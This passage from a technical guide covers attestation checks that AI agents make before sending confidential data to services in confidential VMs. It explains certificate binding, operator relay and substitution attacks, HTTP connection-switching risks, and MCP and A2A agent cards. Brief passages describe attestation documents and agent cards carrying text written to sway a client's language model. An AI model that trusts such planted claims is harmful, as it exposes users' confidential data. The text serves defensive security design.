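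The certificate and the evidence must still belong to the same endpoint. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes this a design requirement. Its system, TL-SLatch, attests that the server's key share for the current connection came from the protected environment, and authenticates the service's name separately.

### Certificates for a machine

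A client can also refuse evidence from machines outside a trusted building. Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, uses the unique identifier that each processor has:

1. The organisation that runs the machines reads each processor's identifier from the maker's certificate or from signed evidence, after verifying the signature.
2. It issues a certificate of its own for that identifier and publishes it.
3. The client verifies the pod's evidence as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence, or in the maker's certificate, with the one in the organisation's certificate.

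A key that an attacker extracts from their own machine fails this test, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The client should take the identifier from the maker's certificate whenever it can. AMD's attestation report also contains the identifier, but someone who can forge a report can put any identifier in it.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. The organisation can withdraw a machine's certificate as soon as it sells the machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for the processor's maker. Sakurai compares the design with four alternatives:

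| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK signing key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | About 300 to 550 ms for a TPM's answer, and new ways to attack the TPM |
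| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that keeps a shared register | Costly registration, such as inspection in person, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The client must trust that organisation's physical security |

The last limitation also applies to the other methods, since each relies on someone's claim about where the machine is. If the cluster's operator issues the certificate, the agent is trusting the operator not to open its own servers and attack the hardware. Such a certificate is still useful if the agent trusts a large cloud provider to guard its buildings but doesn't want the provider's staff or software to read the contract.

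Sakurai also presents TEE Anchor as a defence against relay attacks that use a stolen TLS key. Sakurai assumes that the key can leak only through a physical attack, and explicitly excludes software bugs. A key leaked through a bug like Heartbleed would still allow a relay.

### Evidence in a certificate request

So far the client has checked the evidence itself. A certificate authority can do this instead, before it issues a certificate, and the client then needs only ordinary certificate validation. An IETF draft by Mike Ounsworth, Hannes Tschofenig and colleagues defines how to put evidence in a *certificate signing request*, the message in which a server asks for a certificate. For a confidential pod, the process could go like this:

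1. The guest generates a key pair and gets a nonce from the authority.
2. It obtains evidence whose report data contains a hash of the public key and the nonce.
3. It puts the name, the public key and the evidence in a request, and signs the request with the new private key.
4. The authority checks the signature, has the evidence appraised and confirms that the applicant may use the name.
5. The authority issues the certificate.

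This takes too long to repeat for every connection. According to Sardar and colleagues, issuing a certificate usually takes several seconds to minutes.

A proposed extension to ACME, the protocol that servers use to get certificates automatically, adds device attestation. The certificate authority sends a challenge, and the device returns a signed statement that covers the challenge and identifies the device. The authority can then issue a certificate for the device's identifier, such as a serial number. The extension suits companies that want to recognise their own laptops. It is less useful for inference.example, because a serial number doesn't show who controls a domain name. Its statement formats were designed for phones, laptops and security chips, so a confidential pod would need another format.

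With either method, the client has to know that the authority requires attestation evidence, because an ordinary web certificate looks the same whether or not the authority received any. The agent therefore needs either an authority that issues certificates only after attestation or a marker that a trusted authority puts only in certificates issued that way.

### The certificate a month later

Suppose the authority issues the pod's certificate on 1 March and the agent connects on 1 April. The handshake signature shows that the other end can use the private key on 1 April. The certificate shows that the authority accepted the evidence in March. To conclude that the same software is still running, the agent needs a further assumption about the key.

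If the guest keeps the key only in protected memory, the key disappears when the guest stops, so a signature made with it in April comes from the same guest that started with the approved software in March. If the guest saves the key to disk, the agent also has to check which software can load it again.

Even in the better case, the guest may have changed since it started. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that evidence from when a certificate is issued can't show that a machine stays trustworthy for the certificate's lifetime. Someone may have broken into the running program, or the processor's maker may have revoked the platform. The agent won't notice unless the authority keeps checking and revokes the certificate.

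Someone who has copied the key can use it until the certificate expires or the client learns of a revocation. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) describes the same problem when a website changes its hosting company. If the old company keeps the key and an attacker redirects clients to that company, those clients will accept the connection even though the domain now points elsewhere. Since March 2026, public authorities may issue certificates that are valid for up to 200 days. An authority that serves only attested pods could limit validity to a day or less, because the guests can renew automatically.

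### An issuer inside a TEE

An authority that checks evidence is another party for the client to trust, unless it runs in a TEE and can attest itself. In Contrast, a central service called the Coordinator can attest itself because it runs in its own confidential pod, and it acts as a certificate authority for the other pods. The Coordinator's configuration file, the *manifest*, lists the hashes of the approved pods' policies, the names each pod may use and the acceptable hardware measurements.

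For the contract service, the process would be as follows:

1. The developer starts the Coordinator and gives it the manifest.
2. When an inference pod starts, its Initializer generates a key pair and sends the Coordinator evidence. The Coordinator compares the evidence with the manifest and issues a certificate.
3. The agent connects to the Coordinator and verifies its evidence. Over this connection it receives the manifest and the Coordinator's own certificates.
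4. The agent checks that the manifest contains only software it accepts, then saves one of the Coordinator's certificates.
5. From then on, the agent opens ordinary TLS connections to inference.example and accepts any pod whose certificate leads to the saved one.

The fourth step is essential because the operator can start a genuine Coordinator with a manifest that approves the operator's own program. This Coordinator would have the same measurements as one with the intended manifest.

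This arrangement suits a service with many copies. The agent verifies evidence once instead of for every new pod it connects to, and a passthrough load balancer can route its connection to any of the pods.

It also reduces the opportunities for diversion. Another company's copy of the same software gets its certificates from another Coordinator with different keys, so the agent rejects it. But the first contact remains vulnerable. If an attacker diverts the agent in the third step, the agent will save the wrong certificate and trust the wrong pods from then on. The developer can prevent this by sending the agent the right certificate, or its hash, by another route.

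### The costs of a central issuer

The manifest changes whenever the developer updates the software. Contrast then creates a new *mesh certificate*, which verifies the pods approved under the current manifest, but its *root certificate* stays the same. An agent that saved the mesh certificate will reject the updated pods until it has checked the new manifest. An agent that saved the root certificate will continue without interruption, but it will also accept software it has never examined. The agent in the example should save the mesh certificate, since it doesn't want to depend on whoever can change the manifest.

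Changing the manifest can also revoke certificates, but only all of them at once. Clients that use the new mesh certificate reject every certificate issued under the old one, including those of healthy pods, so the developer has to restart every pod. Clients that saved the root certificate may keep accepting an old pod until its certificate expires. To withdraw a single pod's certificate, an issuer needs either a revocation list that clients fetch or certificates that expire quickly.

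The Coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it is down, new pods can't get certificates. If someone steals its signing key, they can issue certificates for keys outside any TEE, and every client will accept those certificates. To recover after a restart, the Coordinator may need a secret seed that a person keeps outside the guest, so the client should know who that person is. Sakurai makes a similar point about SPIRE, a system that issues identities to programs: a central SPIRE server can verify the evidence of confidential virtual machines, but everyone else then has to trust that server's verification.

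Forged evidence also does more damage when it deceives a certificate issuer. An attacker who shows it to an RA-TLS client deceives only that client, but one who shows it to the issuer gets a certificate that every client accepts. Contrast therefore had a serious flaw before version 1.16.0, when it accepted evidence from any machine. In November 2026, Sardar and colleagues listed what appears to be the same flaw with a score of 9.1, higher than in the July advisory. They also listed a flaw in Contrast's policies with a score of 9.6, which Markus Rudy and two of the researchers had found independently. The Coordinator uses pods' policies to decide which pods to approve, so a certificate is only as reliable as those policies.

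### Public web certificates

A browser knows nothing about the Coordinator and accepts only certificates from public authorities. A pod can obtain one through ACME without letting its private key leave the guest:

1. The guest generates a TLS key and a separate key for an ACME account.
2. It asks the authority for a certificate for inference.example.
3. The authority sets a challenge. The guest can answer by publishing a given value on the website or in the domain's DNS records.
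4. The authority looks for the value, finds it and issues the certificate.

The browser now connects without a warning, and TLS ends in the guest. But the certificate authority has checked only that the requester controls inference.example, so the developer, or anyone with access to the developer's DNS account, can get another certificate for their own key.

In the contract example, the cluster's operator can also do this without changing DNS. It can request a certificate for its own key. When the authority looks for the value on the website, its request arrives at the operator's load balancer, so the operator can answer it. The operator can then terminate the browser's TLS connections, read each contract and forward it to the pod.

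### Preventing or revealing a second certificate

Three measures deal with this problem. The table covers the case where the developer's DNS provider is independent of the cluster's operator and protects its records with DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers.

| Measure | If the cluster's operator requests a certificate | If someone who controls the domain requests one |
|---|---|---|
| CAA record tied to the guest's ACME account | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it |
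| Certificate Transparency monitoring | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Evidence published for the certificate's key | Protects clients that compare the keys | Protects clients that compare the keys |

A *CAA record* is a DNS entry that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for a domain. Public authorities must look it up before they issue one. An optional parameter limits issuance to a single ACME account:

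```
inference.example.  CAA  0 issue "ca.example; accounturi=https://ca.example/acct/1234"
```

If the account's key exists only in the guest, the operator can't use that account, and an authority that supports the parameter will refuse requests from any other account. However, someone who controls the domain can change the record, get a certificate and change it back. The record also has no effect on existing certificates, so the developer should revoke any whose keys are outside the guest. If the guest loses its account key in a restart, someone has to edit the record, and that person could enter their own account instead.

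*Certificate Transparency* is a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. The major browsers reject public certificates without proof that a log has accepted them. A monitor can watch the logs for new inference.example certificates and raise an alarm if one contains a key that didn't come from the guest. The alarm can come only after the authority has issued the certificate, and a log may take up to a day to show a new entry, so the operator may have read many contracts by then. The main benefit is that the operator can't easily do this in secret. Many programs other than browsers don't require proof of logging, so an agent built on an ordinary TLS library might accept a certificate that never appeared in a log. A monitor also can't detect a stolen key, because the thief uses the genuine certificate.

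The third measure is to publish evidence for the certificate's key, as Phala's gateway does. An agent can prevent substitution, even by the domain's owner, by matching this evidence to the key on its own connection. The evidence doesn't directly protect browser users, because ordinary browsers don't check for it. Auditors can compare it with the transparency logs on users' behalf, but this again reveals a substitution without stopping it.

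dstack combines all three measures. It ties the CAA record to an account inside a TEE, monitors the logs and publishes evidence for the keys. For browser users, this removes the cluster's operator as an easy source of false certificates, but the owner of the domain can still deceive them for a while.

*Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025) goes further by running the domain's name service in TEEs. A guest must present acceptable evidence before it can register a key or get a certificate for a name in the domain, and a public log records the policies and the evidence. The developer can no longer edit a record secretly. But whoever registered the domain can still move it to a different name service, and browser users depend on someone else to notice the move.

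## What must an agent check before and while it sends data?

An agent's client software can verify the pod's evidence itself before it sends the contract, whereas a person with a browser depends on others to notice a false certificate. The software must then send the contract over the same connection it verified. Ordinary HTTP libraries often switch connections without notifying the calling program, so the contract can go to the wrong machine even after a correct check.

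### The procedure

Suppose the load balancer passes TLS through to the pod, and the pod provides evidence after the handshake. The client has seven steps:

1. **Get the expected values.** The client needs the host name, the pod's measurements, the hash of its measured policy and the oldest acceptable firmware version. The developer can put these in a signed file and ship the public key for checking it with the client software. A client that takes unsigned values from inference.example may receive the measurements of the operator's own program, which will then match. The file also needs an expiry date, because otherwise the operator can supply an old one that approves a version with a known flaw.
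2. **Open a connection.** The client completes a full handshake and checks the web certificate for inference.example. If it skips the certificate, an attacker can divert it to another organisation's copy of the same software.
3. **Request evidence on that connection.** The client sends a new nonce and nothing confidential. Without this step, it knows only that the other end can use the certificate's key. Many HTTP clients add an access token to every request, and a token sent with this one would reach an impostor before the client had verified anything.
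4. **Verify the evidence.** The client checks the signature chain, revocation, version levels, measurements, policy hash and debug mode. If it checks only the signature, it will accept any genuine guest, including one that runs the operator's program.
5. **Match the evidence to the connection.** The client computes the binder from the exporter value in its own TLS library and compares it with the report data. If it skips this, the operator can relay evidence from the real pod.
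6. **Send the contract on the same connection.** On any other connection, the client doesn't know who will receive it.
7. **Discard the result when the connection closes.** A client that records only "inference.example is verified" will trust the next machine that answers to that name.

With RA-TLS, steps 3 to 5 happen during the handshake, and the client compares the public key instead of an exporter value.

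The client should send nothing if evidence is missing, a timeout occurs or a comparison fails. Under the general attestation architecture, a failed check is expected to reduce the other side's access rather than end it. Ritz and colleagues therefore let the client's policy specify whether to close or restrict a connection when a check fails after the handshake. For the contract, only closing makes sense. They also recommend an error that the application can recognise as an attestation failure. Without one, an agent might treat the failure as a network fault and try again with a tool that performs no checks.

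### When the HTTP library changes the connection

Most programs ask an HTTP library to send a request to an address and leave the choice of connection to the library. The operator can exploit this without breaking any cryptography:

1. The client connects to the real pod, and all its checks pass.
2. The operator resets the TCP connection before the contract goes out. This needs only control of the network.
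3. The library finds the connection closed, opens another and sends the contract there.
4. The operator's server answers this time, with a valid web certificate for inference.example. The library accepts it, because its own rules require nothing more.

Several ordinary features have the same effect:

| Behaviour | How it undoes the check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Connection pool | The library keeps several connections open and may pick one that the client never verified | Store the result with each connection, and put only verified connections in the pool |
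| Automatic reconnection | The new connection may lead to another machine | Run the check whenever a connection opens |
| Redirect | A 307 or 308 response makes the library repeat the whole request, including the contract, at another address | Refuse redirects, or verify the new address against its own expected values |
| Load balancing | A new connection may reach another copy of the service, with a different key | Verify each copy |
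| Two libraries | A script verifies the evidence, then the agent's HTTP tool opens its own connection | Use one component for both jobs |

Verifying every connection takes time, so a client can instead remember the pod's attested public key and, for a limited period, accept later connections that use it. This works while the key exists only in that guest, but unlike a binder for each connection, it doesn't protect against a stolen key. If the client seals the contract to an attested encryption key, a change of connection doesn't expose the sealed part, though an automatic retry may deliver the request twice.

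Replica switching is becoming more common in agent software. The 28 July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the previous version, a session identifier tied a client to the server instance that issued it. Now any instance can handle any request, so even a single action may involve two instances. For example, if a server needs confirmation before it deletes files, it returns a question and some saved state. The client then repeats the original call with the answer, and a different instance may process it.

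With TLS passthrough, all requests on one connection still reach the same pod, so the client has to repeat its checks only when it reconnects. A gateway that ends TLS can send each request to a different instance, even on the same connection. The new release encourages such gateways by requiring clients to put the method and tool name in HTTP headers, which load balancers can use to route requests. A load balancer has to decrypt TLS to read those headers, so a confidential service needs either a sealed body or a gateway in a TEE. MCP servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match, so a gateway that can't open the body can't redirect a call to another tool by changing the header.

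### Where should the check run?

| Place | What the agent has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's HTTP client | The client's own code and its list of expected values | Few TLS libraries make it easy, and every program needs it |
| A proxy on the agent's machine | The proxy, which reads every request | Programs that bypass the proxy get no protection |
| A remote verifier | The verifier's judgement, its signing key and its policy | It learns which services the agent uses, and when |

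Checking in the HTTP client leaves the fewest parties to trust and makes it easiest to compare the binder, since the same program has the TLS connection. But this can be hard to implement. Sardar quotes Markus Rudy, who considers the developers of Edgeless Systems' Contrast lucky that Go's TLS library lets a program supply its own functions to run during the handshake. Rudy has found this design rare in other languages. The separate layer that Rosomakho suggests would avoid having to implement the check in every program.

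A local proxy suits an agent with many tools, especially one that writes and runs its own programs. The proxy opens the outside connections, verifies them and forwards data only over those that pass. A firewall should block every other route out of the agent's environment, or a program that connects directly will skip the check. The proxy must run on a machine the agent's owner controls. A company-wide proxy that terminates TLS for all staff would be one more place where someone could read the contract.

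With a remote verifier, the client doesn't need to understand AMD's and Intel's formats. According to Ritz and colleagues, the client must authenticate the verifier and confirm that its rules for judging evidence agree with the client's. A verifier that accepts any genuine, up-to-date TEE would approve one running the operator's program. The client can compute the binder itself and send it to the verifier for comparison. The pod may instead present a result it obtained from the verifier earlier. A client that requires fresh evidence for each session must reject that result unless the verifier tied it to the current connection.

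For the contract service, the best arrangement is a verifying HTTP client, or a local proxy if the agent has many tools. Either can still use a remote verifier to check the hardware evidence.

### A language model reading the document

An agent that asks its language model whether an attestation document looks valid has not verified the document. A forgery can contain the right field names, the published measurements and a plausible signature, and checking the signature requires a computation over every bit of the document. The document may also contain text written to influence the model, such as a statement that an auditor has already approved it.

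Current models can write and run a program that checks the signature correctly. But if that program opens its own connection to fetch the evidence, its result doesn't apply to the connection on which the agent sends the contract. The source of the program also matters, as it does for encryption code in a web page, because a "verification tool" supplied by the service could simply approve the service. The agent's developer should put the check in ordinary code that runs before every transmission and that the model can't override.

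### Why a successful check gets old

Evidence describes the pod as it was when the hardware signed the evidence, or possibly earlier, because the attesting software can collect its measurements some time before that.

This matters little for a service that only summarises documents and whose software can't change after launch. It matters more for agents, which change more often. Their developers can replace the model, add a tool, rewrite the standing instructions or widen the permissions while a connection stays open.

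Suppose the contract service can also email a finished contract to the other party. The client verifies the service at nine o'clock. At ten, the developer adds a tool that copies every email to an outside archive. At eleven, the client uses the same connection to tell the service to send the contract. The earlier evidence is genuine and belongs to this connection, but it describes the service before the tool was added.

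The launch measurements are the same at nine and at eleven, so new evidence reveals the archive only if something in the guest has recorded the change. The guest software could hash its current list of tools, instructions and permissions and include the hash in the report data with the binder, or it could add each change to a hardware-protected log. Either way, the client has to trust the measured software to report all its changes.

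### New evidence before an important action

Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, proposed requirements for this situation to the IETF's working group on attestation and TLS. They consider an agent that calls tools over long-lived TLS connections and may change at any time. The other side needs to know the state of the platform, the agent's models, tools and policies, and a record of its current context. The draft has two requirements:

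- Before a high-impact operation on an open connection, the other side must be able to obtain fresh evidence that is bound to that connection and covers both the platform and the agent.
- The method should be light enough to work without a new TLS handshake.

Jiang and Wang also recommend limiting how long evidence remains valid and requesting new evidence when it expires or when someone detects a relevant change. They don't define messages or a format for the agent's state.

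Their draft expired on 17 May 2026, but Mihalcea and colleagues included both requirements in the working group's use-case document, with payments, configuration changes and privileged commands as examples. The document also lets a client ask for new evidence periodically, which suits a long stream of similar data. For the email, a request just before the action is more suitable.

Another individual IETF draft, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes standard claims about the integrity of a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the limits on the data it may use. The processor has no information about any of these, so each claim is only as reliable as the software or person that supplies it.

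Sardar argues that repeated checks require evidence after the handshake, because some information about an agent doesn't exist earlier. One of his examples, the weights of a trained model, is weak because a pod can load and measure them before anyone connects. A tool added an hour into the connection is a better example. He also counts one round trip to get new evidence on an open connection and one and a half to re-establish the connection, but generating the evidence may take longer than either.

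An agent should use the same code for its first check and later ones. Sardar quotes Michael Richardson, from a discussion about connecting new devices, as expecting bugs to remain unfixed in a protocol that runs only once at the start.

### The gap between check and use

Some time passes between the signature and the action, however often the client asks for evidence. If the hardware signs at 11:00:00 and the pod sends the email at 11:00:02, the developer could add the archive in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Mihalcea and colleagues state that frequent attestation may shorten the exposure but can't eliminate it. They know of no current system that lets a client confirm that every change followed a policy the client accepts. New evidence also can't protect a contract that the client has already sent.

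The measured software can close part of the gap. The client could include in its request a hash of the tools and permissions it has approved. The software would compare this hash with its current configuration, block changes until the action was complete, and refuse to act if the two differed. This comparison would happen inside the guest at the time of use.

That depends on the software still behaving as its developer wrote it. If an attacker exploits a flaw to take over the running software, it may skip the comparison and report the approved configuration, and the hardware will sign that report. Repeated attestation is therefore better at detecting declared changes than break-ins.

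### Two agents that check each other

A service may also need to check what software is calling it. In *mutual attestation*, each end produces evidence and checks the other's. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant and the central server need to confirm that the others run the agreed program.

Ritz and colleagues require separate binders for the caller and the service. Suppose instead that two companies' agents run identical software and use a binder made from the connection alone. An operator at the other end of the first agent's TLS connection could wait for that agent's evidence and send it straight back. The first agent would find acceptable measurements and the right binder, even though the evidence was its own. With separate binders, the returned evidence would contain the wrong one.

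Mutual attestation has drawbacks for the caller. If the caller uses the same attestation key in several sessions, anyone who sees the evidence can link those sessions. The design lets a caller prove what software it runs without presenting an identity certificate, but an agent on an ordinary laptop can't do this because it has no TEE. Ritz and colleagues also cite a 2023 warning from the Internet Architecture Board that demanding attestation from clients could close off services that are meant to be open. They limit their design to services with restricted access, such as confidential workloads.

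Evidence from both ends of a connection also doesn't cover a third machine. When the contract service passes the text to a translation agent, the client's check covers the translator only if the service's measured code verifies the translator before sending it anything.

### Can an agent's description contain evidence?

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent gives tasks to another. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that lists its skills, its addresses and the login methods it accepts. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines no field for attestation evidence and recommends that clients identify a server by its ordinary web certificate. But a card can declare extensions, and each extension can have its own parameters. A developer could use one to point to evidence, as in this example with invented names:

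```
"extensions": [{
  "uri": "https://inference.example/ext/attestation/v1",
  "required": true,
  "params": {
    "evidencePath": "/attestation",
    "expectedValues": "https://developer.example/release.json"
  }
}]
```

A client must comply with an extension marked `required`. But an operator that terminates TLS could delete the extension's entry from an unsigned card, so the agent must be configured to require attestation whatever the card contains.

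A signature on the card prevents such changes. However, A2A makes signatures optional, and a signed card can name a web address from which to fetch the signing key. If that address is also on inference.example, the operator can replace the card, the signature and the key together, so the client needs to get the key from elsewhere. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish whether the signer deserves trust. He describes attacks that use a copy of a trusted card with only the address changed, and others that put instructions for the client's language model in the card's text.

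A valid signature doesn't bind a card to the endpoint. The card can give the client the address and expected measurements, which is the first step of the procedure, but the client still has to obtain evidence on its connection to that address and match the key or exporter value. Clients are also meant to cache cards, so evidence inside a card can't contain a value from the current connection. It could instead contain a hash of the pod's public key, which the client would compare with the key in the handshake, as with RA-TLS.

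Some of A2A's normal features call for further checks:

- A card may list several addresses, and clients should be able to fall back from one to another. Each address needs its own check.
- Several agents can share one address, with a `tenant` value to tell them apart. Evidence for the machine at that address doesn't show which agent will do the work.
- A service can deliver results later by connecting to an address that the client registered. The contract's summary then travels over a connection that the client never verified, in the opposite direction.

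Similarly, Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* describes the `server/discover` request, which returns a server's supported versions and capabilities, instructions for its use and, optionally, its name. None of these fields is for attestation evidence, and the server supplies the name itself. The standard allows extensions, so a server could announce that it supports attestation. However, the response includes caching rules, and evidence for one connection would be useless to a client that received a cached copy.

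MCP may also get a *Server Card*, a description similar to A2A's. It was still a draft on 26 August 2026, according to Lumar's *MCP server card*. The format has room for other parties' data. *A Well-Known URI Profile for Agent-Callable Commerce Endpoints* (Soden and Walker, 2026) puts business details there, and a pointer to attestation evidence could go in the same place. As with A2A, an agent could tie that evidence to the server only by comparing it with the live connection or by encrypting to an attested key.

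*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that already applies attestation to MCP. The gateway runs in a TEE and checks each tool call against a written policy whose hash is part of the evidence. It also signs a record of the calls and decisions, which an outsider can verify without trusting the operator. By default it issues one record per session, but a developer can have one for each call, which fits MCP's new design better. The project is a developer preview, and its evidence covers the gateway but not yet the tool server behind it. An agent that sends the contract through cMCP can therefore verify the rules that governed the call, but not the machine that receives the contract.
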